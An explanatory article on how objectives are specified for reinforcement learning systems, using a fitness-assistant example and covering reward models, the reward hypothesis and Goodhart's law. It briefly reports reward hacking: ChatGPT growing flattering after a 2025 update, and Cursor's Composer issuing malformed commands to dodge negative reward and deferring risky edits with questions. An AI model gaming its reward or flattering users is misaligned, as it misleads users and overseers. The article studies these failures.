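# Specifying Objectives for Systems That Learn from Measured Results

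## What it means to give a learning system an objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that rates the result, and changes so that highly rated behaviour becomes more common. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robots, advertising systems and the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. The rule that scores each possible behaviour or outcome is the *objective function*, and the system is trained to raise or lower that score. Designers choose this rule, and the system's behaviour comes from training instead of being written out by hand.

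*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of a fitness assistant that a user asks to "improve my fitness". The program reads the user's wearable sensors and sends suggestions, such as going for a walk, lifting weights, resting today or going to bed earlier. Its score depends on the user's heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps.

### Learning from a score

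The *state* is the situation in which the system has to choose, which here includes the last few weeks of readings, the time of day, and what the user did with yesterday's advice. An *action* is anything the system can do next, such as sending a particular suggestion or sending nothing. The *policy* is the rule, usually a trained model, that picks an action in each state. The *reward* is the number the system receives for what it does, such as a daily total for heart rate, sleep and steps. The *horizon* is how many future steps count towards the score.

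Training seeks the policy with the highest expected total reward. In the notation of Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, slightly condensed:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward, $T$ is the horizon, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over random outcomes when the policy $\pi$ chooses the actions. The policy $\pi^{*}$ has the highest average total reward of all possible policies.

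Many tasks have no natural last step, so designers shrink distant rewards, multiplying a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, Murphy calculates, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the quicker route scores higher. A discount factor of $1 - 1/T$ corresponds roughly to a horizon of $T$ steps. If the fitness assistant acts once a day, $\gamma = 0.9$ gives it a horizon of about ten days and $\gamma = 0.99$ about a hundred. A week's rest for a strained calf lowers the user's step count at first but raises it over the following months, so it scores badly over ten days and well over a hundred.

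Policy gradient methods are a common family of algorithms for finding better policies. The policy acts with some randomness, and the training program records which actions earned high or low rewards. It then adjusts the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) to make the well-rewarded actions more probable in similar states. Repeating this process many times moves the policy towards higher total reward.

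### Where the score comes from

The simplest source of reward is a rule that a designer writes by hand. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses one for a small grid game, giving plus 1 for each apple the player collects and minus 1 for each collision with a monster. A designer could do the same for the fitness assistant, with a point per thousand steps, a point per hour of sleep up to eight, and a deduction for every heartbeat a minute above some resting rate. Such a rule is easy to inspect, which makes it easy to see that this one omits strength, injury and whether the user can tolerate the regime.

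In mathematics and programming, a program can score the system's work by comparing its answer with the known one or by running its code against unit tests, which check whether the code returns the right outputs. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The Chinese company DeepSeek used rewards of this kind to train its R1-Zero model, released in January 2025. When a solution is long, checking only the final answer gives the system little to learn from. Scoring the intermediate steps gives it more, but Murphy notes that a program that scores steps is usually harder to build.

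No test suite can grade a summary or a poem. For such work engineers often fit a *reward model*, which is a model trained on human judgements to predict how people would rate an output, and then use its predictions as the reward. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model $r$ gives each answer a number, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the two numbers into the probability that a rater prefers A to B:

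$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting adjusts $r$ to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding ten points to every answer's score would leave all the predictions unchanged. The model therefore ranks answers but has no zero point to mark one as good enough.

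Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This training usually includes a penalty for moving the language model too far from its state before this training, because it can otherwise overfit to the reward model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It is convenient because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not easily have written either.

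A language model can also take the raters' place, working from written principles. Juggins (2025), in *How to specify an alignment target*, divides an objective into a high-level idea, a detailed specification, and an encoding that a training process can use. When the AI company Anthropic first trained an assistant on human comparisons, the idea was that it should be helpful and harmless. Nobody wrote a specification, and the raters' choices supplied most of the encoding. Anthropic's later method, constitutional AI, added a written list of principles, some of which draw on the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. A model ranks answers by these principles, and Anthropic trains the reward model on these rankings and on human rankings for helpfulness. Outsiders can read and criticise the principles, unlike the private judgements of a few hundred raters, but the score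 still depends on how a model interprets the principles.

Live signals come from people using the product. An advertising system can take a click as its reward. Cursor, the maker of a code editor, trains a model called Tab on whether programmers accept the edits it suggests, with over 400 million requests a day to learn from. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, works through a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$ on average, which beats showing nothing only when $p$ is above 25%. The engineers set this threshold through their choice of the two nonzero rewards, based on their own judgement of how much interruption a good suggestion is worth. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its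 predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Commercial products tend to mix these sources. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores ChatGPT's answers on whether they are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its written rules of conduct and popular with users, and the weight given to each score affects how the trained model behaves.

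### Three things called the objective

People use "objective" for the intended goal, for the quantity measured, and for whatever the trained system ends up pursuing. A system can do well by one and badly by another, so it helps to distinguish them.

The *intended goal* is what the designers or users want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The user of the fitness assistant may want to climb stairs without gasping, or to live longer, and may never have decided which. Heart rate, sleep and steps are a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that designers use in place of the intended goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. Hardly anyone wants steps for their own sake, but they are in the formula because somebody believed that walking makes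 people fit. For a user who cycles to work and swims at weekends, the formula rewards the wrong thing. Even a sound proxy is liable to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

A measured reward can differ from the goal it is meant to represent, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it updated ChatGPT and added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reward. Users who tried the update before its release liked it, but the ratings, together with other changes, seem to have made the model markedly more flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

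It is tempting to assume that a system trained on a reward must at least be pursuing the reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that this does not follow, and the arithmetic of training shows why. In the basic policy gradient method, the change to the model's parameters $\theta$ after an action is proportional to

$$R(s,a)\,\nabla_{\theta}\log \pi(a\mid s,\theta)$$

The second factor is the direction that makes the action just taken more probable. The reward multiplies this direction, setting how far to move and reversing the direction if the reward is negative. Suppose the fitness assistant suggested an evening walk because the user had been sitting all day, and the score rose. Training then strengthens whatever process inside the model led from "sitting all day" to "suggest a walk". The update doesn't require the model to represent the score, let alone choose suggestions for its sake.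 On Turner's definition, a system pursues reward only if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. Such an assistant would tamper with the step counter even when it could have got the user walking.

Not everyone accepts this. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, records the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Part of the disagreement is about which algorithms are in question. A program that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward uses predicted reward every time it acts, whereas Turner's argument concerns methods that use reward only to adjust the policy. Turner also now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models are trained on text about rewards before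 reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning may strengthen an existing disposition to seek reward. The narrower claim that reward does not become a system's aim by definition still stands, but whether it does so in a particular case has to be determined by experiment.

Experiments have shown systems pursuing something other than the objective they were trained on. Shah and colleagues trained a player to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, with a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative one for each mistake. During training, a partner who knew the order led the way. The experimenters then replaced this partner with one who always took a wrong order. The player followed the new partner too, skilfully avoiding obstacles while collecting negative rewards, although it could observe its past rewards.

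This failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it for reinforcement learning: outside its training conditions, a system keeps its capabilities but pursues the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues extend the definition to any learning system. In the new setting, the system must be capable of the intended goal but behave in a way that fits a different goal instead. They attribute goals by behaviour alone and make no claim about desires inside the model. Incompetence alone does not qualify. For example, when they turned the player's view upside down, the player got stuck near the top of the map, which was far less harmful than expertly following the wrong guide.

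In these cases the reward itself was right. Shah and colleagues trained a player in a grid game that gave no reward for picking up shields, which protect the player from monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step tests, the player often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. A player trained in 100-step episodes had experienced stretches without monsters and did not make this mistake. A fitness assistant could go wrong in the same way if every user in training was sedentary. The goals "get them to walk more" and "raise the score" would lead to the same advice until an exhausted marathon runner signed up.

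A more competent system does not reliably produce better results. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a system which plans with a biased estimate of reward may do worse when its predictions of the world improve, because it becomes better at pursuing the wrong goal.

### Fixed objectives and revised ones

Suppose the user asks for a resting heart rate below 60 by the end of June, which the instruments can measure directly. The intended goal and the measure are the same, the target is set before training begins, and in July anyone can check whether the assistant succeeded. This arrangement has a *stated target*, as does chess, whose rules define winning.

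"Improve my fitness" is a different kind of request, because it sets a goal without defining what counts as reaching it. The developer fills the gap with a formula that weights heart rate, sleep and steps, and then leaves the formula unchanged. This is a *fixed proxy*. The mathematical problem is as definite as before, with one formula and a best attainable score, but it is uncertain how well the score matches what the user wants. Training cannot expose a mismatch, because the formula is the only source of reward.

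The developer might instead keep changing the formula. If the user reports feeling worn out in week six, the developer lowers the weight on steps and raises the weight on sleep. If the user complains of making no progress in week twelve, the developer adjusts the weights again. This is a *feedback-driven target*, an objective that people or programs revise during training or use in response to measured results or people's reactions. Juggins further distinguishes these targets by who controls the changes. People may design the revising procedure once and let the system follow it from then on, or they may stay in charge of every revision. Juggins admits that the distinction is not sharp, since a procedure that people set once and never change can also be seen as a fixed target.

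Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, in a loop of this kind. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company turns users' responses into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. At first the training pipeline discarded any example in which Composer issued a malformed command. Composer learned to issue malformed commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could bring no negative reward. The engineers then began counting those commands as failures. Later Composer started putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and the engineers changed the reward function again.

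Jackson and colleagues say that each such episode amounts to a bug report. That makes sense only if the reward was supposed to capture something. The engineers could recognise the broken commands as a fault because they already had a fair idea of what good coding help looks like, and the old reward had missed part of it.

It is harder to say what plays that role for the fitness assistant. The week-one formula cannot, since the revisions replaced it. The user's reports of satisfaction might, but then the assistant has a fixed proxy after all, and changing the formula is a means of getting better reports. The standard might be the user's actual fitness, which nobody has defined and which the revisions gradually approach. Or there may be no standard beyond the latest formula, in which case the change in week twelve corrected no error and the assistant has a different objective now than it had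 in the spring. The sensor readings and the sequence of formulas could be identical in each case, so they are not enough to determine whether a system with a feedback-driven target has an objective at all.

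## What a reward signal can and cannot express

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*: everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that a system receives. If this is true, a correct reward exists for the fitness assistant, even if the developer who keeps changing the formula hasn't found it. If it is false, some users want things that no such formula can express.

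What a reward can express depends on what counts as a goal. If a designer already has one exact policy in mind, the reward hypothesis is trivially true. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, the designer can give a reward of +1 whenever the system does what that policy would do and −1 whenever it does anything else. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue that a reward must also put imperfect policies in the right order, because training on a complicated task rarely finds the best one. If the assistant never discovers the ideal programme, it should still score higher for a dull, safe one than for one that puts the user in hospital. A goal in this fuller sense is a ranking of possible behaviours, and the question is which rankings a reward can reproduce.

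### The conditions a goal must meet

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) starts from a person's preferences among *histories*, where a history is everything a system observes and does, in order. Because the outcome of a plan is uncertain, the preferences must also cover *lotteries*, which are lists of possible histories with their probabilities. Four of the paper's conditions on these preferences are the axioms of rational choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

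*Completeness* requires that, for every pair of lotteries, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who is equally happy with an apple or a banana satisfies it. A user choosing between a faster marathon and Sunday lunches with an elderly father may violate it if neither option seems better and the two do not seem equal either.

*Transitivity* rules out circles. If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A must be at least as good as C. Circles can come from a sensible-looking rule. Suppose the user compares activities on heart health, strength and enjoyment, and picks whichever wins on two of the three. For the heart, the user ranks swimming above running above weights; for strength, weights above swimming above running; for enjoyment, running above weights above swimming. Swimming then beats running, running beats weights, and weights beat swimming. No set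 of scores can reproduce this, because each activity would need a higher score than itself. (Defenders of the axiom add that such a user would pay for each swap and end up back at the start.)

*Independence* requires preferences to carry over to mixtures. If the user prefers plan A to plan B, the user must also prefer a coin toss between A and some third option to a coin toss between B and that same option. A limit on risk breaks this requirement. Suppose the user wants as much progress as possible from plans with at most a 5% chance of injury. A gentle plan offers 3 points of progress at 2% risk and a hard plan offers 10 points at 8%, so the user picks the gentle one. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the user starts the plan or rests for the month, with no progress and no risk. The gentle plan becomes 1.5 points at 1% and the hard plan 5 points at 4%. Both are within the limit, so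 the user switches to the hard plan. Bowling and colleagues use a similar reversal to show that goals with a constraint on an average violate independence.

*Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A user who would refuse even the slightest chance of a fatal heart attack, however large the gain in fitness, has preferences that violate this condition.

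Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when there is a utility function $u$ such that the preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility. The system's reward at each step could then be the change in the utility of its history so far, but computing that change can require remembering the entire history. Standard reinforcement learning uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step. To obtain a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need one more axiom, about time.

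They call it *temporal γ-indifference*. Let $t$ be a single step and let $A$ and $B$ be two possible futures that could follow it. In terms of utility, the axiom requires that

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\bigl[u(A)-u(B)\bigr]$$

where $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. Putting the step $t$ in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, but it must shrink every such difference by the same factor and can never reverse one. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when a Markov reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ exist such that $u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$ for every step $t$ and following history $h$.

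A preference for variety violates the fifth axiom. For example, a user might want an arm session after a leg session and a leg session after an arm session. Whichever session the user would prefer with nothing before it, having done that session the day before reverses the preference. The user's preferences are reasonable, but a reward that depends only on today's session cannot represent them.

### When a plain sum is too simple

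Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach the usual sum of rewards by adding conditions one at a time. Their first addition to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms is *memorylessness*: once the system is in a given state, how it got there must not affect the ranking of what comes next. This gives each step two numbers, a reward $r(t)$ and a positive multiplier $m(t)$ on everything that follows:

$$u(t\cdot \tau)=r(t)+m(t)\,u(\tau)$$

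where $\tau$ is the rest of the sequence. The multiplier plays the part of $\gamma(t)$ in the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, except that it may exceed 1.

Suppose the user can spend the spring on thrilling sprints, worth 2, or steady jogging, worth 1, and the summer on a mountain trek, worth 5, or beach walks, worth 4. Sprints leave the user so worn out that the summer brings only a tenth of its usual benefit, so their multiplier is 0.1. The multiplier for jogging is 1. Sprints and the trek then total 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, while jogging and the beach total 1 + 4 = 5. The trek is the better summer after either spring, so the assistant doesn't need to remember the spring when summer comes. But a plain sum, without the multiplier, would give 7 for sprints and the trek and 5 for jogging and the beach, and so would recommend the wrong spring.

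A plain sum is correct only under a stronger condition, *additivity*, which roughly means that a designer can judge each part of a sequence separately and add up the results. A fixed discount factor, such as the 0.99 a day in the fitness example, multiplies the future by the same amount at every step, so designers who use one assume that no step changes the value of the future more than any other.

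*Path-obliviousness* is an even stronger condition, under which only the start and end states matter. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh contrast chess and tennis, where only the result counts, with gymnastics and figure skating, where judges score the whole performance. A request for a resting heart rate below 60 by the end of June is like chess, since the user does not care how the assistant achieves it.

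A plain sum of rewards also fails to express caution. Skalse and Abate compare a certain 5 points with an even chance of 11 points or nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but many people would take the 5. Economists model such caution with a utility that rises ever more slowly as the total grows. Skalse and Abate prove that, when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no second Markov reward can produce a cautious version of an existing reward's total. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the system has already collected, and a Markov reward cannot take that into account.

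### A task that no such reward can capture

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask the same question in the language of tasks. A designer, Alice, wants a learner, Bob, to do something and can communicate with Bob only through reward. Alice might specify the task in any of three ways:

- as a set of acceptable policies, with every other policy unacceptable;
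- as an ordering of policies, in which some are great, some passable and some terrible;
- as an ordering of trajectories, for example "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least reach the halfway point in under twenty".

A reward captures a task if the total scores it produces from the starting state agree with the task's specification. Abel and colleagues prove that, for each way of specifying tasks they consider, some tasks have no Markov reward that captures them.

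One of their examples is a robot on a grid that may move in any direction but must always move in the same one. The smallest version is a loop of two squares, A and B, and the arithmetic is the same as in their two-state example. From either square the robot can move clockwise or anticlockwise, and both moves take it to the other square. The robot may always go clockwise or always go anticlockwise, but it may not mix the two.

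Suppose a clockwise move gives a reward of $a$ on square A and $b$ on square B, and an anticlockwise move gives $a'$ and $b'$. The robot starts on A and alternates between the squares forever, so its total discounted reward is the reward on A plus $\gamma$ times the reward on B, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma^2)$. That factor is the same for every policy, so we can leave it out when comparing them. The last column shows the scores when clockwise moves give 1, anticlockwise moves give 0 and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

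| Move on A | Move on B | Acceptable? | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clockwise | clockwise | yes | $a+\gamma b$ | 1.9 |
| anticlockwise | anticlockwise | yes | $a'+\gamma b'$ | 0 |
| clockwise | anticlockwise | no | $a+\gamma b'$ | 1 |
| anticlockwise | clockwise | no | $a'+\gamma b$ | 0.9 |

The scores of the two acceptable policies add up to $a+a'+\gamma(b+b')$, and so do the scores of the two unacceptable ones. No choice of the four rewards can therefore make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones, because the acceptable policies would then have the larger sum. In the example, rewarding clockwise moves makes one acceptable policy the best of the four and the other the worst.

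The reasoning is similar on a larger grid. If always moving left and always moving up were both best from every square, then left and up would both be best moves in every square, and a robot that switched between them would score just as well.

Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to the fifth axiom, because the right move on B depends on the last move on A. They set aside another kind of counterexample from the 2021 paper, in which Alice prefers one of two policies that differ only in a state the robot never reaches. They hold that two policies that produce identical histories cannot differ in how well they serve a goal.

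These failures also occur outside contrived puzzles. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a reward could express each set. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They warn that these trends may depend on the environments they chose.

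### Goods with no common scale

A robot on a loop at least has a clear ranking of its policies. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang to ask whether people always have one. Happiness and justice may be *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. A walk on the beach and a good breakfast may be *incommensurable*, meaning that no common unit measures both. Chang observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. They conclude that anyone who writes down a Markov reward has to reject both incomparability and incommensurability.

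The completeness axiom alone rules out incomparability, but it would let someone prefer a walk to a breakfast without any common unit for measuring them. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms together supply that unit by producing a single scale on which the gap between a walk and nothing is an exact multiple of the gap between a breakfast and nothing.

Equal rewards can represent indifference between two options, but not an inability to compare them. Suppose a user is torn between training for a faster marathon and keeping up Sunday lunches. If the user were indifferent, an offer of free running shoes would tip the choice to the marathon. A user who is just as torn after the offer was never indifferent, but an assistant trained on equal rewards would push for the marathon because of the shoes. The user will eventually do one or the other, but this may show only that they had to choose,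 not that they preferred what they chose.

Even when people can compare their aims, they may not want to trade them at a fixed rate. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can rank policies the same way as a goal combining several Markov rewards only if that goal amounts to a fixed weighted sum of them. The fitness formula, with its weights for heart rate, sleep and steps, has this form. A user who wants the weakest of the three to be as strong as possible has a clear goal, but no choice of weights expresses it outside a few degenerate cases.

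### Ways round the limits

The most direct remedy is to add the relevant part of the past to the state. If the robot's state records its last move as well as its square, a reward of 1 for repeating that move captures the task. A record of yesterday's session does the same for the user who wants variety, as does a running total for the cautious gambler. Engineers can also attach a *reward machine*, a small device that tracks what has happened and changes the reward accordingly. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an ordering of four policies that reward machines can produce but Markov rewards cannot. *Linear temporal logic*, a formal language for conditions such as "always" and "eventually", can produce the same ordering. But when the policies and the environment are deterministic, each policy either satisfies a formula in that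 logic or does not, so the formula cannot rank three policies from best to worst.

Someone still has to decide which parts of the past the state should include. Recording everything avoids that decision, but the number of possible histories grows so fast that the system rarely encounters the same one twice, which makes learning very hard. A larger state doesn't help with incomparable goods or with a user who accepts no risk at all, because those preferences break other axioms. Enlarging the state also comes up in debates about agents whose objectives change.

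Another remedy is to keep several rewards separate. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that for any given set of deterministic policies, some collection of Markov rewards characterises it. An example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) shows why the designer cannot simply merge the rewards afterwards. In a fitness version of that example, an assistant serves 80 beginners and 20 trained athletes. A hard session gives a beginner +1 for progress and −1 for comfort, while rest gives 0 for both. Each athlete gets +1 for both. The developer wants the most progress while keeping total comfort at zero or above, so the best plan gives hard sessions to exactly 20 beginners, chosen at random.

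The two can be merged into a single reward, progress plus $\lambda$ times comfort. A hard session for a beginner is then worth $1-\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the best plan gives hard sessions to all 80 beginners, and if $\lambda$ is above 1, it gives them to none. If $\lambda$ is exactly 1, a hard session is worth nothing, so the score is the same however many beginners get one. No value of $\lambda$ makes the plan with 20 the only best plan.

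Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study goals that violate only continuity. Under their "Safety First" axiom, any chance of a particular disaster, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe one. Such goals need a pair of numbers. The system first compares the probability of avoiding the disaster, and compares ordinary expected reward only if those probabilities are equal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* proves that for such ranked rewards, under a condition like ordinary discounting, there is always a policy that is best from every starting state and needs neither memory nor randomness. Constrained problems such as Szepesvári's lack that guarantee. The designer must mean the ranking literally, because the system would give up any amount of ordinary reward for the smallest gain in safety. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals with no trade-offs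 at all may be uncommon in practice.

One can also accept the axioms as a test that a goal must pass. Bowling and colleagues state the conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds, without affirming or refuting it. They grant that people often choose irrationally, but they distinguish expressing a goal from acting in pursuit of it. Skalse and Abate draw a blunter conclusion in the title of a workshop paper, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. The theorems do not conflict. The two groups disagree over whether a goal that breaks an axiom is defective or is a real goal that reward fails to capture, and the answer may differ between axioms. A circular preference leaves the assistant with no best activity to recommend, whereas a preference for variety gives it clear instructions, and reward fails to capture that preference only because of the choice of state.

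Whether a reward signal can express an objective can also depend on how widely an axiom applies. Many training algorithms add an *entropy bonus*, a reward for keeping the choice of action random. The usual independence axiom rules this out, because it implies that a mixture of two equally good actions cannot be better than either of them. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies independence only to chance events in the environment, not to the system's own randomisation, and the entropy bonus then follows from the axioms.

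### No reward, or no known reward

A goal that no reward can express is different from a goal whose reward nobody knows how to write. Abel and colleagues provide an algorithm that takes a model of the environment and Alice's specification, then either constructs a Markov reward that fits or reports that none exists. Its running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. For the robot on the loop, it would report that none exists, so even a more ingenious designer could not find one.

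Nobody can run this test on "improve my fitness". The test requires a model of how the user's body and habits respond to every piece of advice, and a list of the acceptable policies, and the developer has neither. The user's goal may still satisfy all five axioms and have a reward that expresses it.

Some goals fall between those a reward can express and those it cannot. Skalse and Abate consider the instruction that a robot should always be *able* to return to its starting point, whether or not it does so. A suitable reward exists for any one known environment, but writing it requires working out every state from which the robot can return. No single reward expresses the instruction in all environments.

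Designers can also choose the wrong reward for a goal that another reward would express correctly. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, also aims each day to beat the previous day's time. If improvement earns a reward and getting slower carries no penalty, the runner scores highest by repeatedly slowing down and improving again. An equal penalty for getting slower removes this incentive.

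One complaint about the runner's slow days could lead the designer to the missing penalty, but on the two-square loop, the designer could keep changing the rewards forever in response to accurate feedback without finding a reward that fits. A designer who hears that the robot never goes anticlockwise can raise the reward for anticlockwise moves, but will then hear that it never goes clockwise. To fix this, the designer would also have to let the robot's state record its last move.

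## Proxy measures and why they fail under optimisation

Developers rarely find out whether a reward could express their goal exactly. They train on something measurable that has tended to rise and fall with the goal. Central banks chose policy targets in much the same way in the early 1970s, and the term "Goodhart's law" comes from the breakdown of the correlations they relied on.

### From monetary policy to a general adage

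Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they set targets for the quantity of money in the economy. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with national income. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and that the breakdowns were worst for the measures the banks had targeted. The oil shock and a property crash could explain some of the disorder, but not why the targeted measures were affected most.

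At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when an authority starts using it for control. He meant it as a joke and based it on only limited observations. His explanation was that people who know an authority is basing its decisions on a number have a reason to change their behaviour to meet it, and an authority that has announced a target has a reason to overlook this and claim success.

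The most quoted version came later, from writers on accountability. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart had described a tendency in economic statistics, but Strathern's sentence applies to every measure without exception, and the mathematics does not support it in that form.

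### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use "Goodhart effect" for any case in which optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four causes, all of which could affect the fitness assistant.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the assistant tries forty routines for a week each and keeps the one with the highest score. The winner is probably a good routine that also had a lucky week, in which the weather was fine or the wristband counted a bumpy bus ride as steps. Choosing the highest score favours luck as well as good routines. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

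*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the system into conditions unlike those in which the developer observed the relationship. Among people who walk between 2,000 and 12,000 steps a day, more steps may go with better health. The assistant, rewarded for every extra step, urges the user towards 40,000, which injures their tendons. The relationship can fail because the developer's formula was too simple, like a straight line fitted to a curve that bends only outside the data. It can also fail because the process itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.

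In *causal* Goodhart, the system changes the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. Fit people tend to have slow resting hearts, but beta blockers, a common heart medicine, would improve a fitness score based on resting heart rate within days without making the user fitter. An intervention can also change a relationship that the developer had understood correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a good model of wind speeds to site windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind.

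*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with aims of its own. If the user's employer pays a bonus for high fitness scores, some employees will clip their wristbands to their dogs. In a well-known story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Goodhart's monetary targets seem closest to this variant, since he blames people who adjusted their behaviour to the target.

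These effects often occur together, but they call for different responses. A better sensor reduces the luck in the weekly score but does nothing about the dog or the tablets. *Embedded Agency* (2019) rates the regressional kind as the easiest to deal with, because anyone who knows how noisy a measure is can discount high scores. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as the system optimises harder.

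### How much of a high score is real

The discount for noise is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let a routine's score be $M = V + E$, where $V$ is its true value to the user and $E$ is the error. Suppose that $V$ and $E$ are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a routine scores $m$, its value and its error must add up to $m$. The two have identical distributions, so neither can be larger on average, and each has an expected size of half the total:

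$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid M=m]=\frac{m}{2}$$

A routine that scores 4 is therefore worth about 2. More generally, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that the true value's share of the score is $\mathrm{Var}(V)/(\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(E))$.

Choosing from more routines still helps here. On average, the best-scoring of 100 random routines has a score of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8, while the best-scoring of 10,000 has a score of about 5.4 and a true value of about 2.7. A developer who believes the scores will overestimate the chosen routine's value, but the routine with the highest score is still the best choice.

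This conclusion depends on how the error is distributed. If the error is normally distributed, very large errors are so rare that a high score nearly always requires some real value. A *heavy-tailed* distribution makes extreme errors much more common. For example, the wristband might be accurate on most days but record 90,000 steps on the day it goes through the tumble dryer. In the table, $V$ is still normal, but the error follows a standard heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

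| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

With heavy-tailed error, a routine's expected value peaks at a score of about 3 and then falls back towards zero, the value of an average routine. A score of 20 requires either an extremely good routine or a very large error, and such errors are far more common, so the developer would do better to choose a routine that scores 3 than one that scores 20.

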